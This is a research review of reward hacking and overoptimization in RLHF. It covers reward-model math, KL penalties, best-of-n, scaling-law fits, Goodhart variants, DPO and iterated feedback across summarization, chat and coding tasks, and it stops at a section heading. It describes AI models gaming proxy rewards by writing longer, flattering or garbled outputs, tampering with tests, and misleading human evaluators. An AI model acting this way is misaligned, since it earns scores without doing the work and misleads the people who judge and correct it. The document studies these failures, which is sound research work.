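# How the Choice of Benchmark Task Shapes Conclusions about Reward Hacking

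## Reward hacking and the tasks on which it is studied

Reward hacking is behavior that earns an AI system a high score in ways that do not serve the goal behind the score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) lists two cases that predate today's language models. In one, a boat in a computer game circled and kept hitting the same target. In the other, a 2017 summarization model wrote barely readable text because it scored well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. For current language models, the score usually comes from a second model that imitates human judgments, or from automatic tests.

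Most of the evidence about reward hacking in language models comes from a few tasks, such as summarizing Reddit posts, answering questions in a chat and writing short programs. These tasks differ in where their labels come from, how long the outputs typically are and how good work is distinguished from bad, and any of these differences may affect the results.

### How a language model learns from feedback

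Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of outputs. It starts from a supervised model, which is a pretrained language model trained further to imitate example answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts as the example answers.

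Preference pairs come next. A person reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 65,000 of these choices from paid labelers.

The choices then serve to train a reward model, typically a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an output. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2026) derives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

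$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An output that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the output the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The loss is large when the rejected output has the higher score.

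The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and a summary's score can't be compared with the score another reward model gives a chat reply. Differences between scores can be read as predicted preference rates, but only where the reward model is reliable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that its helpfulness model's predictions were very accurate on ordinary outputs, but that there were significant failures once training pushed the scores much higher.

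The last step optimizes the policy, the field's word for the language model that researchers train or sample from. Most of the RLHF studies use PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It usually maximizes the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)}.$$

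Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ is a number that the researchers choose. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the supervised model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. It does not correct the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues add that training is meant to move the policy some distance from the supervised model.

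Comparing KL figures across tasks also requires care, because the log ratio of a whole output is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten nats over a 40-token summary is a larger change per token than ten nats over a 200-token answer.

Best-of-n has a similar effect without further training of the policy. It draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried it with n of 4, 16 and 64 on a question-answering model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with reinforcement learning on the same reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. PPO typically reaches a much larger divergence,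 according to Lambert, so an experiment with best-of-n alone covers only light optimization.

Either method will find whatever the reward model gets wrong. Even if the model's errors cancel on average, the top scorer among 64 samples is more likely than a random sample to be one that the model overrates. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes the general point that optimization can amplify a preference model's errors, whereas passive use would average over them. The danger is greatest for outputs unlike anything in the preference data.

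Newer training also uses verifiable rewards, where a program such as a math checker or a set of unit tests replaces the reward model. This removes the errors a reward model makes in imitating human preferences, but the program can still miss mistakes.

### True quality, the evaluator's verdict and the proxy reward

Studies of reward hacking involve three quantities, and many of the disagreements in the field come from treating two of them as one. True quality is what the designers want. The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximizes. The verdict is an evaluator's later judgment of how good the outputs are. The evaluator may be a person, another reward model, a test suite or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs).

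An invented example shows how they can differ. A Reddit user writes that the kitchen sink has leaked for a week and the lease ends on Friday, and asks whether to tell the landlord now or wait until the deposit is back. Summary A reads: "Sink has leaked for a week, lease ends Friday. Tell the landlord now, or wait for my deposit?" Summary B is longer and smoother, and adds that the landlord has been ignoring the user's messages, which the post never mentions.

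A has higher true quality because B invents a fact that changes the question. A rater with thirty seconds may well choose B, which seems to cover more. A reward model trained on such raters' choices might score B higher by 1.1, which corresponds to a predicted 75% preference for B. The proxy reward and the rater's verdict would then agree but both be wrong, and the results would not reveal the error. With five minutes, the rater would choose A while the proxy reward still favored B, and researchers could detect the disagreement. If a classifier that checks whether the post supports the summary replaces the reward model, the proxy reward favors A, and a hurried rater who still picks B will report that training has made the summaries worse.

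Wen and colleagues measured some of these relations for Python programs. Their proxy reward was whether a program passed two simple tests, which they chose after watching how people check code. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdict, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdict.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, both to compute the reward and as one of its evaluators. The classifier rated 64% of news summaries as fully supported by the article before training and 95% after. Human raters, who were told to answer "no" at any slight deviation, put the share at 27% before and 57% after, on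 a sample of 100 articles. Both measures suggest a real improvement. The gap between classifier and raters was about as wide before training as after it, which suggests that the classifier was lenient more than that it was hacked. Still, the classifier's figure alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

In some experiments, researchers deliberately define true quality as the score from a larger reward model, called the gold reward model. They can then measure "true quality" easily on as many outputs as they like, but strictly speaking, they observe only how two reward models diverge.

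### What the words mean in chat and in code

Overoptimization is the stage at which more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy really does score higher on the proxy, but the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in 2020, when labelers' approval of summaries first rose and then fell as optimization continued.

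The term "reward hacking" is used more loosely. Eisenstein and colleagues treat "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "reward over-optimization" as names for the same phenomenon. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter formal definition, which requires that optimizing the proxy reduce true quality. In the broad sense, reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward without serving the goal, which also includes cases where a policy's true quality stays flat.

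The meaning of reward hacking also differs between fields. In research on chat and summarization, it mostly means a drift across many outputs, as when answers grow longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted. No single long answer is a hack, and the evidence is an average or a curve. In research on code, it more often means an act within one attempt, as when a model rewrites a test or writes a program that returns the expected values without computing them. Researchers can count these acts and report a hack rate, the share of attempts that contain one. Wang and colleagues place verbosity and flattery at the bottom of a four-level scale and tampering with tests, tools and logs at the top. A hack rate of 5% and a five-point fall in win rate (the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers one model's output to another's) measure different things, even when both papers use the term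 "reward hacking".

### The recurring tasks

The table lists the most common tasks. Three of its sources have not been mentioned earlier. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares several kinds of preference label. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduces a reading test on long texts, and *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduces a collection of 10,000 programming problems.

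| Task | What the model writes | Who or what supplies the labels | Can a correct answer be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | A short summary of a Reddit post | Paid labelers under close supervision (Stiennon and colleagues) | No answer key; a reader can compare claims with the post |
| Anthropic helpfulness dialogues | The next reply in an open-ended chat | Crowdworkers with their own idea of helpfulness (Bai and colleagues) | Mostly not |
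| WebGPT answers | A paragraph answering a Reddit user's question, with references | Paid labelers (Nakano and colleagues) | In part, against the references |
| StackExchange answers | An answer to a technical question | Upvotes by users of the site (Singhal and colleagues) | Often, by trying the advice, but the labels do not record this |
| XSum with a factuality reward | A one-sentence summary of a news article | An entailment classifier (Roit and colleagues) | Support in the article, yes; overall quality, no |
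| QuALITY questions | A choice of answer, in some studies with an argument for it | Readers without a time limit (Pang and colleagues) | Yes, against a key |
| APPS problems | A Python program | Unit tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, as far as the tests reach |
| Other coding and agent tasks | Code changes and actions with tools | Tests or other automatic checks, sometimes within the model's reach (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, if the checks are thorough and intact |

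"Human preference" means different things in the upper rows. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what was helpful, and the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time. The researchers expected little fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken links. Nakano and colleagues made their model quote its sources so that labelers could judge accuracy without doing their own research. The StackExchange upvotes come from people who were not labeling for an experiment.

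The factuality reward on XSum measures one aspect of summary quality and does not include human preference. There was good reason to choose factuality, because earlier work had found that only 20% of the dataset's reference summaries follow from their articles. But a summary can score well on the classifier by copying the article or by leaving nearly everything out, and Roit and colleagues name both as risks.

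QuALITY has the most reliable answer key. With unlimited time, new readers' majority answer matched it on 93.5% of questions. Training does not have to use the key, however. Wen and colleagues cut each question to two options, had the policy argue for its choice, and rewarded it using reward models of human judgment. Their evaluators then had three minutes per question, for passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used the key only to measure true quality, so theirs is one of the few designs in which all three quantities can be observed.

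Unit tests can pass wrong programs. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the programs by GPT-Neo, a 2021 model, that had passed on problems with only two tests, and 8 of the 12 were wrong. On problems with three tests, 1 of 6 was wrong. They put the false positive rate below 1%, because the tests had rejected hundreds of other wrong programs. For reward hacking, the share of passing programs that are wrong matters more than this rate, since training reinforces the programs that pass. Tests can also reject correct programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) observes that correct programs often fail because they run too slowly.

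The most direct way to justify applying a finding from one row of this table to another is to repeat the experiment on the other row with the same method and the same kind of evaluator. Failing that, one would need to know which feature of the first task produced the result, and that the second task shares it. A hack that works because hurried readers like long answers could plausibly carry over from WebGPT to the helpfulness dialogues, but it seems unlikely to carry over to APPS, where unit tests don't reward longer programs.

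## Curves of quality against optimization in summarization, chat and instruction following

Researchers can measure overoptimization by optimizing several policies against the same proxy reward, each to a greater degree, and plotting an evaluator's judgment of quality against the amount of optimization. With a perfect proxy, the curve would only rise. Most of the curves plotted for Reddit summaries, chat and general instructions turn down at some point, but it is much less clear what determines where.

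### Two early measurements

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies moved further from the supervised model than others, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization the labelers' approval fell well below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

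At about 250 nats, the far end of the curve, the policy's summary of a post about a broken fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". Most of the published samples from this point follow the same template, although they keep the rough gist of the posts. Any reader would notice this hacking, so the decline on this task doesn't depend on having careful evaluators.

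In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues also varied only the proxy. They used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to select summaries from one supervised model by ROUGE and by three reward models. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, so the location of the peak depends on the proxy even on a single task.

The reward model also became less accurate on optimized outputs. It agreed with labelers on about 70% of pairs from the supervised model and 62% of pairs from the optimized policy. But the labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to 60% (the 60% has a standard error of 6 points), so some of the reward model's drop may be because the pairs were harder to tell apart.

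For chat, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. With larger reward models, this divergence began only after more optimization.

This design catches errors from a limited sample of comparisons but, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, misses errors that both halves share. If crowdworkers like confident answers with broken links, both reward models will learn to reward them and no gap will appear. A gap is also weaker evidence than a decline, because it can open while the second score is still rising, just more slowly than the first. Bai and colleagues did see poor final results when they trained policies against small reward models and scored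 them with a 52-billion-parameter one.

They also noticed that the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They attribute this to the fact that, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows linearly. Later papers therefore often plot the square root of the KL divergence on the horizontal axis.

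Bai and colleagues trained a single policy on both helpfulness prompts and red-teaming prompts, in which people try to elicit harmful replies. On the red-teaming prompts, the policy's scores ended up at the extreme upper end of the scores in the preference data, while on the helpfulness prompts they stayed well inside the usual range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness. The two kinds of prompt seemed to be at different points on their curves, even though the policy, reward model and training run were the same. However, the researchers inferred this from the distribution of scores and did not measure where quality peaked for each kind of prompt.

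### A gold reward model in place of people

Fitting a formula to such curves takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model in place of people. Their prompts came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and covered a broad range of requests. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from that project, labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or with PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

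With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement erodes. Gao and colleagues note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

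The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which gives

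$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance (four times the peak's KL divergence), and the reinforcement learning curve does so at $e$ times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the KL divergence). These ratios hold for any coefficients. The coefficients determine the peak's height and position, which someone needs to know to decide when to stop training.

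Suppose best-of-n has $\alpha = 0.8$ on two tasks, with $\beta = 0.2$ on task A and $\beta = 0.16$ on task B (these coefficients are invented). The gold score then peaks at 0.80 on task A, at 4 nats (n of about 147), and at 1.00 on task B, at 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, task A | Gold score, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
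| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Researchers who stopped at n = 64 would see no overoptimization on either task. At n = 1,000, they would see a slight decline on task A and none on task B. Both curves would visibly bend down only at very large n, where task A would have lost a third of its peak gain and task B 7%.

The peak is more sensitive to the coefficients in reinforcement learning, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at about 20 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 moves it to about 106 nats.

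Gao and colleagues used the last two values of n in the table, 1,000 and 60,000. The KL divergence is $\log 1{,}000 - 999/1{,}000 \approx 5.9$ nats for the first and $\log 60{,}000 - 59{,}999/60{,}000 \approx 10.0$ nats for the second. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula in their setting. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated from low to high KL divergence, but they did not choose it in advance in the same way.

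Larger proxy reward models had lower values of $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit all sizes, so larger proxies peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

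Three other results from the paper concern what does not matter, or matters less than one might expect:

- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.
- Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.
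- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar result in summarization. At the same average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. So the proxy score seems a better basis than KL divergence for comparing the two methods on both tasks.

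### Why the coefficients could differ between tasks

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is true quality plus noise, and selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. Let $X$ be true quality and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed. The expected quality of an output with proxy score $c$ is then

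$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. For example, two tasks might each have a true quality variance of 1, with all averages at zero. On the first, trained labelers produce an error variance of 0.25, so the fraction is 0.8. On the second, hurried crowdworkers produce an error variance of 1, so the fraction is 0.5. An output two standard deviations above the proxy average would score higher on the second task (2.83 versus 2.24) but have lower expected true quality (1.41 versus 1.79).

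Gao and colleagues link this effect to $\alpha$. The effect can't explain a peak in quality because the fraction is always positive, which means expected quality always rises with proxy reward. If a reward model had only random errors of this kind, optimizing against it would be less efficient but would never make the policy worse.

They attribute the decline, and most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and quality breaks down on outputs unlike the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the preference data, so the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any labeler saw.

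In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this breakdown using UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with preference labels, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They called a response "supported" if a model of the reward training data gave every token in it a non-zero probability in its context. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

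The task should affect how soon a policy reaches such outputs. A summary limited to 48 tokens leaves less room for novelty than an open-ended reply, and varied preference data cover more of the outputs a policy might produce. This is plausible, but none of these studies isolates the effect of the task.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may often be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

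Because KL divergence in reinforcement learning is a sum over tokens, output length can change the coefficients even if hacking is identical. If outputs on one task are five times as long and the policy changes equally per token, then $d$ is about 2.2 times as large for the same behavior. The fitted $\beta$ would be smaller by the same factor, and $\alpha$ would also change. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its KL divergence depends only on n.

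### When large errors are not rare enough

The shape of the errors' distribution matters as well as their size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied its effect on RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law, where this probability might fall as $x^{-3}$, is heavy-tailed.

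They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction is short. Take all outputs that score above some threshold $t$, and raise their combined probability from $p(t)$ to $c/t$. Since each scores at least $t$, they now add at least about $c$ to the average. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

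$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log (1/p(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. As an invented example, let $c = 5$ and $t = 1{,}000$, so that the policy produces an extreme output 0.5% of the time. If $p(t) = t^{-3}$, the KL divergence is about 0.07 nats. With a light tail, $p(t) = e^{-t}$, it is about 5 nats and stays near that value as the threshold rises further.

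If true quality is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, such a policy gains almost nothing in true quality. It nearly always behaves like the supervised model but occasionally produces something that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty does not rule it out, because the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model stays small. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without bound.

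They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one to score 16,000 outputs from a chat model and to search for sequences with extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The search also found no sequence that would let a policy gain much reward while staying close to the chat model. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

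If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should keep rising with more optimization, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that a policy exploits to get a high score may make outputs worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

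One of their examples shows that a proxy can fail under optimization even when its error depends only slightly on quality. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs and noisy, but right on average, for middling ones. If the noise is wide enough, the highest scores will go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, so stronger selection can't raise quality beyond the top of the middling range.

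These conditions all depend on the reward model and the kind of output, so they could hold on one task and fail on another. A pass-or-fail reward, like the one used on APPS, is bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart in this sense can't occur, although weak tests remain a problem.

### Limits of the gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues worked only with the InstructGPT prompts. In a footnote, they report "visually similar" results on WebGPT's question-answering task but give no curves or coefficients. They say that confirming the results in other settings would be extremely valuable.

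"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that reward models may be substantially correlated. In its experiment, the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same kind of answer, optimizing against the proxy raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement.

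One sample in the paper's appendix uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it was a confused answer about a tornado, at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues include the sample to show that single questions don't follow the smooth average trend. But the gold model also scored the pothole answer, which is wrong, above the correct answer, a sponge.

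The labels were also cleaner than human ones, since the output the gold model scores higher is always labeled as better. Proxies trained on the same number of human comparisons would probably have been worse, and the peak might have come earlier. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. For these reasons, the fitted curves may well be more optimistic than those for training on real human feedback, but the size of the difference is unknown.

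### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took the formula back to Reddit summaries, with a different training method and a different evaluator. They studied DPO (direct preference optimization), which skips the reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. DPO treats the quantity

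$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the reward of output $y$ and adjusts the policy so that preferred outputs get higher values than rejected ones. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method holds the policy to the supervised model. IPO and SLiC, the other two methods in the study, use the same quantity with different loss functions.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, with seven values of $\lambda$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Policies with loose constraints often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

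The decline is somewhat surprising, since there is no separate reward model to exploit and the policy generates no outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible outputs. Many policies fit the pairs equally well, and some give high probability to outputs that aren't in the data. In an artificial example with just a few possible sequences, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences outside the data.

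The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls with $d$, the square root of KL divergence, but don't show which formula is right. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between the shapes would be hard to detect.

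Length explains at most part of the exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but the decline remained and may have worsened. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Length alone predicted the DPO reward of a model's own outputs better for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and better under tight KL constraints than under loose ones. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL constraint relies more on simple features.

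An appendix reports the same experiment on the Anthropic dialogues, using DPO and SLiC to train Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The curves again show overoptimization. This is the study's closest approach to a comparison between tasks, but both the model and the dataset changed, and the appendix gives no fitted coefficients.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

If the decline comes from outputs that the reward model has never seen, an obvious response is to collect new preferences on the optimized policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, and each round starts with a fresh reward model and the same coefficients. Each round then adds $(d/k)\,(\alpha - \beta \log (d/k))$, and the total is

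$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$, which grows more slowly with every round but never stops growing. Gao and colleagues did not expect this to hold for very large $k$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the experiment in four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. Much of its setup follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tested combining several reward models as a remedy. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the outputs, the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

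After one round, gold scores collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, they stayed positive even at high KL divergence for the main ways of combining the data and the reward models. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far gave the best results. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design.

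This result matches the prediction of diminishing gains, but not the assumptions behind it. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. In the experiment, that version did badly because a policy that overoptimized early could not recover. The most reliable version restarted from the supervised model each round and improved only the reward model. Its benefit is therefore better described as a lower $\beta$ than as a sum of short steps.

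### Which parts of the result recur

| Study | Task | Evaluator | Does quality fall with more optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | TL;DR summaries | Human labelers | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful and harmless chat | Reward model trained on other comparisons | Scores diverge; poor final results with small reward models |
| Gao and colleagues | InstructGPT instructions | 6-billion-parameter gold model | Yes |
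| Rafailov and colleagues | TL;DR summaries | GPT-4 | Yes, but little or not at all for the largest model with IPO |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Anthropic dialogues | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues | UltraFeedback instructions | 8-billion-parameter gold model | Yes, with most methods |
| Wolf and colleagues | AlpacaFarm instructions | 7-billion-parameter gold model | Yes, but less after repeated rounds |

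The hump is well supported. It appears with several training methods, model families and kinds of evaluator, and human ratings showed it on TL;DR before anyone used a gold model. A fixed reward model trained on human preferences for summaries or chat would very likely produce it under enough optimization. But every row in the table concerns short or medium-length text and a reward learned from preferences, so the table is not evidence that the same curve appears when the reward comes from unit tests.

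The claim that a KL penalty does no more than early stopping rests mainly on work by Gao and colleagues. Testing it elsewhere would require comparing policies trained with and without a penalty at equal KL divergence. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score rose consistently only near the starting policy, which is compatible with the claim but isn't the same comparison. Bai and colleagues used a penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary, and Wolf and colleagues used an even smaller coefficient, so neither experiment tests the claim. The heavy-tail theorem gives a reason not to rely on the penalty, but only under a condition that was not observed in the reward models tested.

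The weak effect of policy size is also unsettled, since Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Bai and colleagues offer some indirect support, because policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model gained proxy reward at roughly the same rate per unit of $d$. In the TL;DR experiments with DPO, however, size mattered a great deal. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the supervised model under the same constraint and overoptimized almost immediately. These results may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models do better. Wolf and colleagues still cited the two-size result as part of their reason for using a small policy, although they used different instructions and models, on which nobody had tested it.

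There is no evidence that the coefficients transfer between tasks. The studies differ not only in the task but also in the policy, the size of the reward model, the number of comparisons, the evaluator and the scale on which they report quality. A peak at 20 nats in one study and 100 in another could reflect any of these differences. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would have to change only the prompts and their labels, keep the models, the number of comparisons and the evaluator fixed, and fit the same formula to both sets of results. Until someone does this, researchers can't use a KL limit that works for summaries to decide when to stop training on chat.

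## One remedy tried on three tasks

A policy can earn high scores by exploiting the mistakes of one reward model. A natural remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores so that a mistake only one of them makes counts for less. Two groups tested this in 2023. One used a single set of instructions and concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization, while the other used three tasks and concluded that ensembles help but do not prevent some kinds of reward hacking.

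### A favorable result with a gold reward model

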